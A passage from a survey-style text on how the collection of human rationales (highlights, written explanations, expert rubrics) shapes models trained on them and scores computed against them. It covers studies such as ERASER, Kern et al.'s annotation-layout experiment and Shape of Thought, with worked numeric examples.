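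In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added that structure after collection by having GPT-5 split HelpSteer3's reasons into separate, concrete points and remove generic remarks. In one comparison of two sets of advertisements, the points included a missing product name and a broken 100-character limit. They then trained a model to list its own points and choose a response. The model received a reward only if it made the same choice as people, and the reward was larger if its points matched people's points. It beat models trained on the choice alone by three percentage points on one benchmark and seven on another.

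For their test set, the same researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points, because they had found that more or fewer often indicated poor feedback. This filter could also exclude good reasons, since a single false statement can settle a comparison, and HelpSteer3's annotators had little room for three separate points in 50 words.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Judging the Justification*, that a model's reason can be sound without resembling a person's, and can resemble a person's while relying on unsupported claims. They therefore object to methods that compare the two, including *R-Align* (2026), in which a model checks a judge's reasoning against an expert's explanation. Their alternative uses human preferences but no human-written reasons. It scores a model's reasons by whether the evidence supports them, whether they cover the important differences and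 whether the verdict follows from them. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on examples chosen with these scores reached 76.2% accuracy on one benchmark and 52.0% on another, compared with 73.5% and 48.3% when trained on verdicts alone. Human-written reasons are therefore not the only way to improve on training with verdicts, but the two methods have not been compared on the same model and data.

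### Rubrics written by experts

Before anyone grades a response, an expert can also state the reasons in a rubric, a list of criteria that people or models can apply to many responses. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and +10. Each criterion had to cover one point, be either true or false, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether a response met it.

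Like the 30-second rule, these requirements favour qualities that graders can verify. An expert can easily write a criterion for whether a response gives the right filing deadline, but it is harder to write one for sound judgment about which of several risks matters most. Limiting each criterion to one idea can also distort the weights. If an expert splits a requirement worth 8 points into two criteria and gives 8 points to each, the requirement counts twice as much.

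*RubricBench* (2026) required experts to write two to ten yes-or-no questions for each task without seeing any responses. The questions could cover implicit needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The restriction prevents experts from tailoring the criteria to a response they already like, but also from adding a criterion for a serious mistake they did not foresee. An experiment could measure this trade-off by having some experts write rubrics before seeing the responses and others afterwards.

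Pay and recruitment vary widely. The six experts who wrote rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026) were colleagues who received a handbook with worked examples but no outside payment. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric grading with preference judgments, law-firm staff worked pro bono, while experts hired through the company Snorkel AI typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators who checked whether responses met existing criteria earned more than the local market rate for technical annotation. These studies do not clearly show how pay affects the work, because people paid differently also differed in expertise, employer and task. Even within *JudgmentBench*, a difference between paid and unpaid experts could come from how they joined the project.

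The usual measure of rubric review, how often a second expert agrees with the criteria, can be misleading. In *PRBench*, a second expert read each finished rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But approving a criterion is much easier than thinking of it independently, and Schroeder and colleagues found that people apply far more of a model's labels when the labels are shown to them as suggestions. Two experts working independently might therefore write quite different rubrics. A reviewer who considers the criteria one at a time may also agree with all of them without noticing that an important one is missing.

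## What models learn from distorted rationales

Training changes a model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a target. Pay, wording and selection tools can affect the model by changing that target, which is either a set of highlighted words the model should rely on or a written explanation or solution it should reproduce.

### Highlights as a target for attention

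Models such as BERT use attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each word of a text and which add up to 1. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained classifiers on highlights by adding an attention loss to the usual loss for wrong labels:

attention loss = −Σ [ *aᵢ* log *âᵢ* + (1 − *aᵢ*) log(1 − *âᵢ*) ]

Here *aᵢ* is 1 if word *i* is part of the highlight and 0 otherwise, and *âᵢ* is the attention the model gives that word. A word adds a large amount to the loss if it is highlighted and the model ignores it, or if it is unmarked and the model concentrates on it.

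Sullivan's participants highlighted all five words of "worst movie I have seen" more often when they could drag across text than when they had to click each word. Suppose a model puts all its attention on this phrase, either spread evenly across the five words or almost entirely on "worst". Its attention loss depends on which words are highlighted in the training example.

| Model's attention | Loss if the highlight is the whole phrase | Loss if the highlight is "worst" |
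|---|---|---|
| 0.20 on each of the five words | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.96 on "worst", 0.01 on each other word | 18.5 | 0.1 |

When an annotator marks the whole five-word phrase, the loss is lowest if each word gets 0.2. If the interface doesn't allow dragging, the annotator may mark only "worst", which changes the target to 1 for that word and 0 for the other four, even though the review and its label stay the same.

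The narrower target may do little harm here, because "worst" expresses the verdict by itself. It is riskier for the remark that most click-only participants reduced to "destroyed". A model that learns to treat this word as a sign of a bad review could misjudge praise for a disaster film.

The attention loss treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, including words that an annotator skipped to save clicks. Missing highlights do less harm in the method Zaidan and colleagues used in 2007, because it adds no penalty for relying on unmarked words.

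### Written explanations as text to predict

When a model learns to predict an annotator's explanation word by word, its loss is:

loss = −Σ log *p*(word *t* | item, earlier words)

The training loss measures how well the model predicts the annotator's words, not whether those words explain the label. Doubling the probability of the annotator's next word lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.69, whether that word is "implies" in a stock template or "leans" in a real reason.

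Templates can also become more common in a model's output than in its training data. Suppose 20 of 100 explanations for similar items use one template and the other 80 each give a different reason. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, with 20% for the template and 1% for each other reason. If the model then always outputs the single most probable explanation, it will produce the template every time. Real models generate one word at a time, and reasons that begin with the same words share probability at first, so the effect will often be weaker.

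### Five task layouts and five models

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest experiment on whether the design of a labelling task affects models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 Prolific annotators to five layouts of the same task, deciding whether tweets contained offensive language and whether they contained hate speech. Three people labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each layout. The researchers then trained BERT separately on each layout's labels, repeated the training ten times, and tested every model on a common set of labels from all five layouts.

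The accuracy figures below are balanced, which means that they give equal weight to tweets with and without the label.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | BERT accuracy, offensive | BERT accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
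| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators applied each label least often when they could tick both on one screen, much as the students in Smyth's study chose fewer items when they ticked boxes. When annotators went through the whole set twice, they applied each label less often if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have been tired by then.

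The models' accuracy differed by only two or three percentage points, but their predictions differed more. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on separate questions agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.86 to 0.90. The predictions of the model trained on the one-screen labels agreed with the others at an alpha of only 0.68 to 0.75.

Some of this disagreement may come from the annotators rather than the layout, because each layout had a different group of annotators. A sixth group that repeated one of the layouts would have shown how much two models differ when only the annotators change. The models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned to reproduce the labeling patterns specific to that layout.

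Because the experiment studied labels, it makes a similar effect for rationales plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to highlight text by dragging or clicking, collect thousands of highlights from each group, and train the same model on each set. Sullivan's ten reviews are far too few for such a test.

### When human highlights help

Earlier studies suggested that highlights could help models. Kamp and colleagues report that Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that highlights raised accuracy by between 0.4% and 3% on three tasks. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn from Explanations?*, found highlights more useful than free text for a model that retrieves relevant examples.

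Kamp and colleagues tested the attention loss more widely, using four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 task versions built from six datasets. Some highlights marked annotators' reasons for a label, as in e-SNLI, while others came from word-level labels that people had supplied for another purpose. Adding highlights improved the average score on six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model, and made almost no difference on e-SNLI.

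Highlights helped BERT most when it had to recognise arguments about topics missing from its training data, raising its F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79. On the same task, the other three models scored 3% to 7% lower with highlights than without. Even a large gain for one model therefore doesn't reliably predict what another will learn from the same annotators.

Kamp and colleagues compared broad and narrow highlights in HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts in which several annotators marked words in each post. They trained models on broad highlights, which included every word that any annotator had marked, and on narrow ones, which included only the words that all of them had marked. The broad highlights improved the score of the model ModernBERT by 22% and the narrow ones by 14%. For another model, Pythia, the gains were 7% and 3%. The researchers conclude that including disputed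 words helps.

The baselines make this conclusion doubtful. Both versions have the same posts and labels, so a model trained without highlights should score about the same on each. But without highlights, ModernBERT scored 0.50 on the broad version and 0.55 on the narrow one. With highlights, it scored about 0.61 and 0.62, and Pythia scored about 0.62 and 0.64. The broad highlights produced larger percentage gains because those models started from lower scores, and their final scores were no higher. With only three training runs per setting, chance could explain the differences.

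Kamp and colleagues also tested whether a highlight's sufficiency predicts how much it helps training. Sufficiency is how little the model's confidence in the correct label changes when its input is only the highlighted words. More sufficient highlights did not reliably improve training more, so a requester cannot use this measure to identify the annotations worth paying for.

### When human-written explanations help

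Written explanations help or hurt a model depending on whether it has to write them itself or is given them with the question. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, trained the language model T5 both ways on human-written explanations of commonsense questions.

| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | Model writes an explanation with its answer | Model receives the human explanation |
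|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (first version) | 69.5% | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| ECQA | 57.2% | 51.3% | 98.9% |

The annotators who wrote these explanations knew the correct answers and often revealed them, so the figures in the last column do not show that the model learned to reason. For a new question, the model would have no human-written explanation to use. Yao and colleagues also found that training on more examples with explanations barely improved the model. They infer that it learned to rely on the explanations but did not learn the knowledge they contain.

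Models may also have to learn how annotators phrase their reasons. A T5 model trained on e-SNLI without explanations labelled 90.7% of test pairs correctly, but only 67.6% when Yao and colleagues added human explanations to the test. A model trained with such explanations reached 98.1%. The first model did worst on neutral pairs, and the researchers suspect that negative phrasing misled it. If so, "doesn't mean" confuses a model that was not trained on the annotators' stock phrases, while a model that was can use the phrase to infer the label.

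In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) give stronger evidence that a model can learn a collection artifact. They noticed that ECQA's explanations always discuss the correct option before the wrong ones. To test whether T5 had learned this order, they shuffled the sentences within each explanation.

| Explanations in training | Test: original order | Test: shuffled | Test: no explanation |
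|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Original order | 97.8% | 76.3% | 31.4% |
| Shuffled | 97.3% | 96.6% | 38.1% |

Shuffling the sentences lowered the score of the model trained on the original order by more than 21 percentage points, although they still contained the same information. The model had partly learned to choose whichever option came first. Shuffling the training data removed nearly all of this weakness but not the answer leakage, because the explanations still revealed which option was right. Both models trained on explanations did much worse than the untrained one when they had to answer without explanations.

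Explanations can still be useful when they don't reveal the answer. For QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another, people wrote general statements, such as one relating density to weight, that were designed not to leak the answer. T5 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly without these statements. A model trained with all of them reached 81.5% when it also received them at test time. Sun and colleagues found a similar gain in CoS-E, but only 59 of the 1,221 explanations they classified gave background knowledge without leaking the answer.

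They also trained T5 to write explanations, then trained a second model on its output. The second model scored 44.6% when given T5's imitations of ECQA at test time, well below the 57.0% it could have reached without explanations. The comparison between human and model writing is unfair because the people knew the answer and T5 had to write without it. T5 was also much weaker than later models.

### Training on explanations that models wrote

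More recent studies mostly use model-written rationales, which researchers can generate by the thousand. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 datasets and kept those that led to the correct answer. They then trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 either to write a rationale before its answer or to give only the answer.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets overall. They helped most on difficult tasks. They also improved calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy, on 12 datasets. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed.

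To learn why rationales sometimes hurt accuracy, they replaced each one with meaningless placeholders of the same length. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content rather than their length or position. They then examined 100 questions that only the model trained with rationales got wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 cases and merely restated the question in another 23. For example, when asked to classify a question about which position Willie Davis played in baseball, the model wrote that the question was about the position he played. The model had learned to write text that resembled an explanation but didn't explain the answer, and training on humans' templated explanations carries the same risk.

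How a researcher combines the label and the rationale also matters. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared several methods on Chinese tasks such as reading comprehension and detecting a writer's stance. Tencent's model Hunyuan-turbo wrote the rationales after seeing the correct labels, as e-SNLI's annotators did. The researchers trained Qwen models of several sizes and averaged the results over five tasks.

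| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale before the label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rationale after the label | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Separate examples, one pooled loss | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only the last method beat training on labels alone at every size. Shi and colleagues explain that a pooled loss averages over all the words, so long rationales outweigh short labels. If a label has two words and its rationale has 98, the label makes up 2% of the average. With separate losses, the label and the rationale count equally. The gain was large for the smallest model but less than half a point for the two larger ones in the table.

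The same arithmetic would apply to explanations that people wrote. If a minimum word count led annotators to pad their explanations, a pooled loss would give more weight to the padding and less to the label. Shi and colleagues did not test this, but separate losses would be an easy precaution.

### Human solutions compared with wrong ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written reasoning as training data. They trained models on worked solutions from people, on model-written solutions with correct answers, and on model-written solutions with wrong answers. The models were Gemma-2 (two and nine billion parameters), Llama-3.1 (eight billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion).

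The problems came from MATH, the competition dataset behind PRM800K; GSM8K, the school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected; and MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers randomly picked one correct and one wrong solution where both existed. They found only 594 GSM8K problems with a wrong solution, so they cut the other two GSM8K training sets to that size. Each MBPP set had 354 solutions.

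The table gives the highest test accuracy that each model reached.

| Test and model | Human solutions | Model solutions, correct answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH, Llama 8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH, Qwen 1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
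| GSM8K, Qwen 1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |

In most rows, training on solutions with wrong answers improved the model more than training on correct human solutions. The exception is Qwen in mathematics, which had little to gain because it already solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems before this training.

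Some of the results favor wrong solutions over human ones only when maximum accuracy is compared. On MATH, Llama's best score was 23% with wrong solutions and 19% with human ones, but its average was higher with human solutions, at 17% compared with 15%. The advantage of wrong solutions on GSM8K is more secure, since Llama averaged 49% with them and 25% with human ones.

A solution with a wrong answer can still contain useful steps. One problem asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from six subjects if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The larger model split the choices into sensible cases, but it counted six ways to choose two subjects from three, rather than three ways, and so got 15 instead of 9. Another of its solutions reached 9 by counting the same case three times. Chandra and colleagues examined ten of this model's solutions with wrong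 answers and found that six had only minor problems. Of the ten they examined with correct answers, four had faulty reasoning.

Correctness mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The models solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. Countdown has no human solutions to compare.

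### Closeness to the model, or missing steps?

Chandra and colleagues think model-written solutions work better partly because they resemble text that the trained model would produce itself. They measured this resemblance by the loss at the start of training, which is lower when the model can already predict the text well. For the small Gemma model on MATH, the initial loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on those from the larger model.

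They tested the idea by having the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Training on the paraphrases raised the small Gemma model's best score on MATH from 17% to 20% and the nine-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. All three models tested on MBPP also improved. This is good evidence that something in how people write solutions makes the solutions harder to learn from, since the paraphrases were meant to keep the mathematics the same.

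But closeness alone is not enough. The researchers also had the larger model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false rules. These had a starting loss of 0.59, almost as low as the good ones, yet training on them cut the small model's score to 8%. When a quarter of the training data was flawed solutions and the rest was correct ones, the small model scored 18%, about the same as with human solutions.

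The small model's own solutions are another problem for the explanation. They should be closer to its output than any others, but training on its own wrong solutions gave a best score of 15%, below the 17% for human solutions. Training on its own correct solutions gave 19%, compared with 23% for the larger model's. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because the small model had produced correct solutions to only 1,295 problems.

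Human solutions may also leave out steps. People often skip what they expect a reader to fill in, and an annotator paid per solution earns more per hour by writing shorter ones. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a person might write 4 × 24 ÷ 16 = 6, whereas a longer solution would state the number of dozens, then the number of cookies, then each person's share. A model that learns from the short version has fewer intermediate words in which to work out the answer.

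Missing steps could even explain the higher starting loss, because a leap in the argument is harder to predict than a small step. That would make the effects of closeness and completeness hard to separate. The paraphrases don't separate them either, because they can restore missing steps. In a published example, the human solution gives the area of a circle of radius 1 as π(1²) without stating a formula. The paraphrase adds that the area comes from πr², despite the instruction not to add details. It also ends with the fixed final-answer sentence that the researchers' prompt requested, which the human solution lacks. Some of the gain could therefore come from restored steps or from a more consistent format.

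One example cannot show how often this happened. A better test would make four versions of human solutions, with or without the missing steps and with or without paraphrasing. If adding steps in the writer's own style raised accuracy, requesters could improve the data by asking annotators to write out every step and paying for the extra time. If only the paraphrasing helped, more detailed instructions would do little, and having a model reword the solutions would be cheaper.

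### Reasons inferred from ratings

Most datasets of human judgments contain no reasons, and some researchers try to reconstruct the missing reasons. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started with human ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5 for how engaging a short story is. They gave a reasoning model the story and the annotators' instructions and had it write several chains of reasoning, each ending in a rating. They kept the first chain whose rating matched the person's as the inferred reason.

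In one example, the model reasoned that a story had jarring scene changes, vivid but incoherent imagery and an abrupt ending, and rated it 2 for engagement. Zhang and colleagues used such reasoning to train models as raters. For models they could not retrain, they had a language model summarise the reasoning into more detailed instructions. Both methods brought the models' ratings closer to people's, and the new instructions also made ratings more consistent across models.

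Better predictions do not show that the inferred reasons are the raters' own, because the filter checks only the final rating. If a model picked ratings from 1 to 5 at random and gave an argument for each, ten attempts would produce at least one match for 89% of stories (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A good model does much better than chance, but different arguments can still lead to the same rating. The person who gave the story a 2 may have disliked the genre or compared it with the previous story.

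Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match makes the reasoning more likely to resemble the rater's but does not guarantee it. Like the onlooker in Nisbett and Wilson's account, they can suggest a plausible cause for a choice without knowing the real one. One way to test an inferred reason would be to change the feature it mentions. If jarring transitions lowered the rating, the same people should rate the story higher, on average, after an editor smooths the transitions.

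This may not matter for a model that only has to predict ratings, but it does if researchers treat the inferred reasons as data about human judgment or give the new instructions to people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the instructions might improve human ratings too, though they did not test this. Under one instruction, stories that attempt several layers of ideas should count as more complex even if the attempt does not fully succeed. Annotators who followed that rule would agree with each other more, but they might be applying a standard that the original raters never used.

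## What a score against human rationales measures

How requesters collect highlights can also change the score of a model that wasn't trained on them, because benchmarks compare models' explanations with human ones. The most common measures come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues.

### Overlap scores

Suppose a method marks a set of words *M* and the human reference is a set *H*. Precision is the share of *M* that is also in *H*, and recall is the share of *H* that is also in *M*. Token F1 combines them:

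F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 |*M* ∩ *H*| / (|*M*| + |*H*|)

A second ERASER measure compares the phrases a model marks with those a human marked. It divides the number of words two phrases share by the number that appear in either, and counts the model's phrase as correct if the result is above 0.5. If the model marks "worst" and the human marked "worst movie I have seen", the model gets no credit, because one word out of five is 0.2.

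These two measures can rank models differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model to select words from film reviews and classify each review from those words alone. When they also trained it on human highlights, its token F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285, but its phrase score rose from 0.012 to 0.124. The phrase score was perhaps so low without the highlights because the model chose scattered words.

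Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a fixed set of words. For these, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when the words people marked rank above the rest. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without a baseline. On CoS-E, the model's attention weights scored 0.606, but random importance scores reached 0.594.

### One method, two references

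In Sullivan's experiment, the median participant marked 5.7% of the words with clicking and 14.2% with dragging, or about 11 and 28 words in a 200-word review. Suppose two reference rationales for the same review have these lengths, and the longer one contains all 11 words of the shorter. Method A marks exactly the 11 words, and method B marks exactly the 28.

| Token F1 | Click-only reference (11 words) | Dragging reference (28 words) |
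|---|---|---|
| Method A (11 words) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Method B (28 words) | 0.56 | 1.0 |

Against the longer reference, method A has perfect precision but a recall of only 11/28 (0.39), so its F1 is 22/39 (0.56). The model and both explanations are the same in each column, yet which method scores higher depends on whether annotators could drag. With real references, one would not be contained so neatly in the other, but Chiang and Lee found a similar change in rankings when only the instructions differed.

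### Deleting words to test faithfulness

Overlap measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, ERASER deletes words and records how the model's confidence in its original prediction changes. If *p* is the probability the model gives that prediction, then:

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlights)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlights only)

If a model is 95% confident that a review is negative, and its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If its confidence falls only to 90% when it sees just those words, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

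DeYoung and colleagues applied several methods to one model of film reviews.

| Method | Match with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human rationales best. LIME did best on both faithfulness tests but matched the human rationales barely better than chance. Faithfulness and agreement with people don't always conflict, since LIME led on all three measures for e-SNLI.

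Annotators' habits can affect the faithfulness test too. In its simplest form, ERASER deletes as many words as annotators marked on average in that dataset, so a switch from clicking to dragging would change how many words are deleted. The figures in the table are averages over deletions of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so they don't depend on how many words annotators marked.

Deletion also produces text unlike what the model normally reads. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with a program that changed the model's confidence only when it recognised a review as incomplete. The comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out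 that a large language model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is deleted, may refuse to answer, or may change its answer because a comma is missing.

### Human highlights under the same tests

If human highlights were a gold standard for explaining models, they should do well on these tests themselves. Carton, Rathore and Tan checked this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), using six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They reversed the sufficiency scale so that 1 is the best score on both measures.

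Results depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, was the most accurate of the four models tested, but in five of the six datasets human highlights were less sufficient for it than for simpler classifiers. The highlights' comprehensiveness for RoBERTa ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so the model often kept much of its confidence when the highlighted words were removed.

Sometimes a low score was the annotator's fault. One highlight supported a claim about an album's release date but left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In another case, the annotator had a sound reason for marking "sits" and "laying" to show that two sentences about a man on a couch contradicted each other, but the highlight's sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the two words conflict.

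A model's default answer can also distort the scores. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they marked little or nothing in harmless comments. Suppose the model is 95% confident that a comment is harmless, and still 92% confident when given no text. An empty highlight then has a sufficiency of 0.97, although it contains no evidence.

Carton and colleagues correct for this with the "null difference", *D*, which is the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on an empty input:

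normalised sufficiency = 1 − [*p*(full text) − *p*(highlights only)] / *D*

normalised comprehensiveness = [*p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlights)] / *D*

They also treat negative differences as zero and keep the results between 0 and 1. For the harmless comment, *D* is 0.03 and normalised sufficiency is 0. For an abusive comment, the model's confidence might be 95% on the full text, 8% on an empty input and 80% on the highlights alone. Its raw sufficiency would be 0.85, lower than the harmless comment's, but its normalised sufficiency would be 0.83. The correction removes the advantage of empty highlights, but it doesn't help when the model ignores good evidence.

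Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on highlighted words alone. On e-SNLI, this model beat the ordinary full-text model, which lost accuracy when given only the highlights. The highlights therefore seemed insufficient partly because the full-text model had not been trained on inputs like them. But the gain may also reflect answer leakage, because a model could learn to infer the label from how much the annotators marked and where. The annotators knew the label, could not mark the premise of a neutral pair, and marked close to 40% of the words for entailment but 16% for neutral.

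Carton and colleagues then removed random words from the highlights. In film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell quickly, which suggests that the highlights contained several phrases that each supported the verdict. A method that marks only one of those phrases may identify a good reason for the verdict and still have low recall.

### Merging annotators who disagree

When several people highlight a text, the reference also depends on how the requester combines their choices. Muscato and colleagues studied this with 20,000 English posts from HateXplain, each annotated by three people, and 7,000 Portuguese comments from HateBRXplain, each annotated by two experts. Annotators agreed more on the Portuguese comments than on the English posts, in both labels and highlights.

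One English post insults people who support refugees and immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and a third called it merely offensive. Each marked the words that explained their label. Keeping only the words that a majority marked leaves six. Keeping every word that anyone marked leaves nine, adding "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", which only the third annotator marked. The majority vote therefore discards part of the dissenting annotator's rationale.

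Muscato and colleagues show two models' highlights for this post. A model trained on majority votes marked exactly the six majority words, and one trained on graded highlights marked exactly the nine words in the union. Each would get an F1 of 1.0 against the reference it matches and 0.8 against the other.

They compared the merging methods across whole datasets by training models whose attention had to follow the merged highlights. The soft version, which gives each word a graded weight, also used graded labels. The table shows the better of the soft version's two variants.

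| Highlights used in training | English: token F1 | English: label accuracy | Portuguese: token F1 | Portuguese: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.651 | 69.6% | 0.745 | 90.4% |
| Union | 0.612 | 67.4% | 0.556 | 89.7% |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.635 | 65.9% | 0.535 | 90.4% |
| Soft | 0.681 | 68.4% | 0.655 | 90.9% |

In Portuguese, label accuracy varied by just over one percentage point, while token F1 ranged from 0.535 to 0.745. In English, even random sampling came close to the majority vote on token F1.

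The models differed between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the reference as the 200-word example does. Muscato and colleagues also used a single random seed, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. There were only two Portuguese annotators, so a "majority" that differs from the union must mean that both marked the word, which is stricter than requiring two out of three.

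### Differences between people and differences between tasks

Two sets of highlights can differ because of the task or the people. Sullivan's click-only result is good evidence of a task effect, since similar groups marked the same reviews with different tools. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard instead kept the task and pay the same within each dataset and compared Black, Latino and White annotators, dividing each group into people under 36 and people over 37.

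Every item had one annotator from each of the six groups. The researchers compared highlights only where all six had chosen the same label, which left 522 of 1,243 items. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to other people's. Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar in the two sentiment datasets.

The researchers then compared the highlights with explanations of 16 models. For each group, the explanation method marked the same share of words as that group did on average, so a group could not score badly just because its members marked more. On sentiment, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except among White annotators in one dataset. The average token F1 was only 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054.

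Wording, tools and pay can't directly explain these gaps, because they did not vary between groups. Individual differences might explain some of them, since no item had two annotators from the same group. Requiring six people to agree on the label also favours clear-cut items, so the gaps could be larger on more ambiguous ones. A better experiment would randomly assign several people from each group to mark rationales in the same texts by clicking or dragging. Comparing the tools within a group would show the effect of the tool, and comparing people from the same group who used the same tool would show how much individuals differ.

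### Models' own highlights and edits

Language models can also highlight the evidence for their own answers. In a later version of their 2024 comparison, Brandl and Eberle tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The models' highlights usually agreed less with people's on harder texts than on short film reviews. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on long news articles about forced labour, and from 0.12 to 0.24 on claims about climate change. But the people who annotated the climate claims averaged a kappa of only 0.36 with one another, so 0.24 is closer to human agreement than it looks.

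Brandl and Eberle also masked highlighted words in the reviews and news articles and measured how far a model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the model's own highlights had at least as much effect as masking human ones, especially for the first tenth of the words. It also had more effect at first than masking words chosen by methods that calculate importance from a model's internal signals. This second comparison favored the highlights, because the researchers searched for the most damaging order in which to mask the human and model highlights, while the other methods used their own rankings.

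In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI pairs, then explain each prediction by editing the text as little as possible to reverse it. The same model then classified the edited text. The researchers measured faithfulness by how often the prediction changed, and human alignment by the share of edits that fell inside human highlights.

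In one version, the model first listed the words behind its prediction and could edit only those. For Qwen2.5-32B on film reviews, this raised the share of edits inside human highlights from 0.425 to 0.602 but cut successful reversals from 92.0% to 82.4%. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the extra step makes explanations look more human but also makes them less faithful. Their full results are more mixed, because alignment with the highlights rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, while reversals rose in 11 and fell in nine. The conclusion best fits the three largest Qwen models, for which alignment rose and reversals fell on both tasks.

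Larger models generally did better on both measures, so closer agreement with people can go along with greater faithfulness. But reversals partly measure writing skill. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would sway almost any competent classifier, whether or not "dull" had decided its original answer.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that needs no human highlights. Other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations made the predictions more accurate by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is evidence that models' explanations contain information about their behaviour, even if they don't describe every cause.

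### When a human reference is useful

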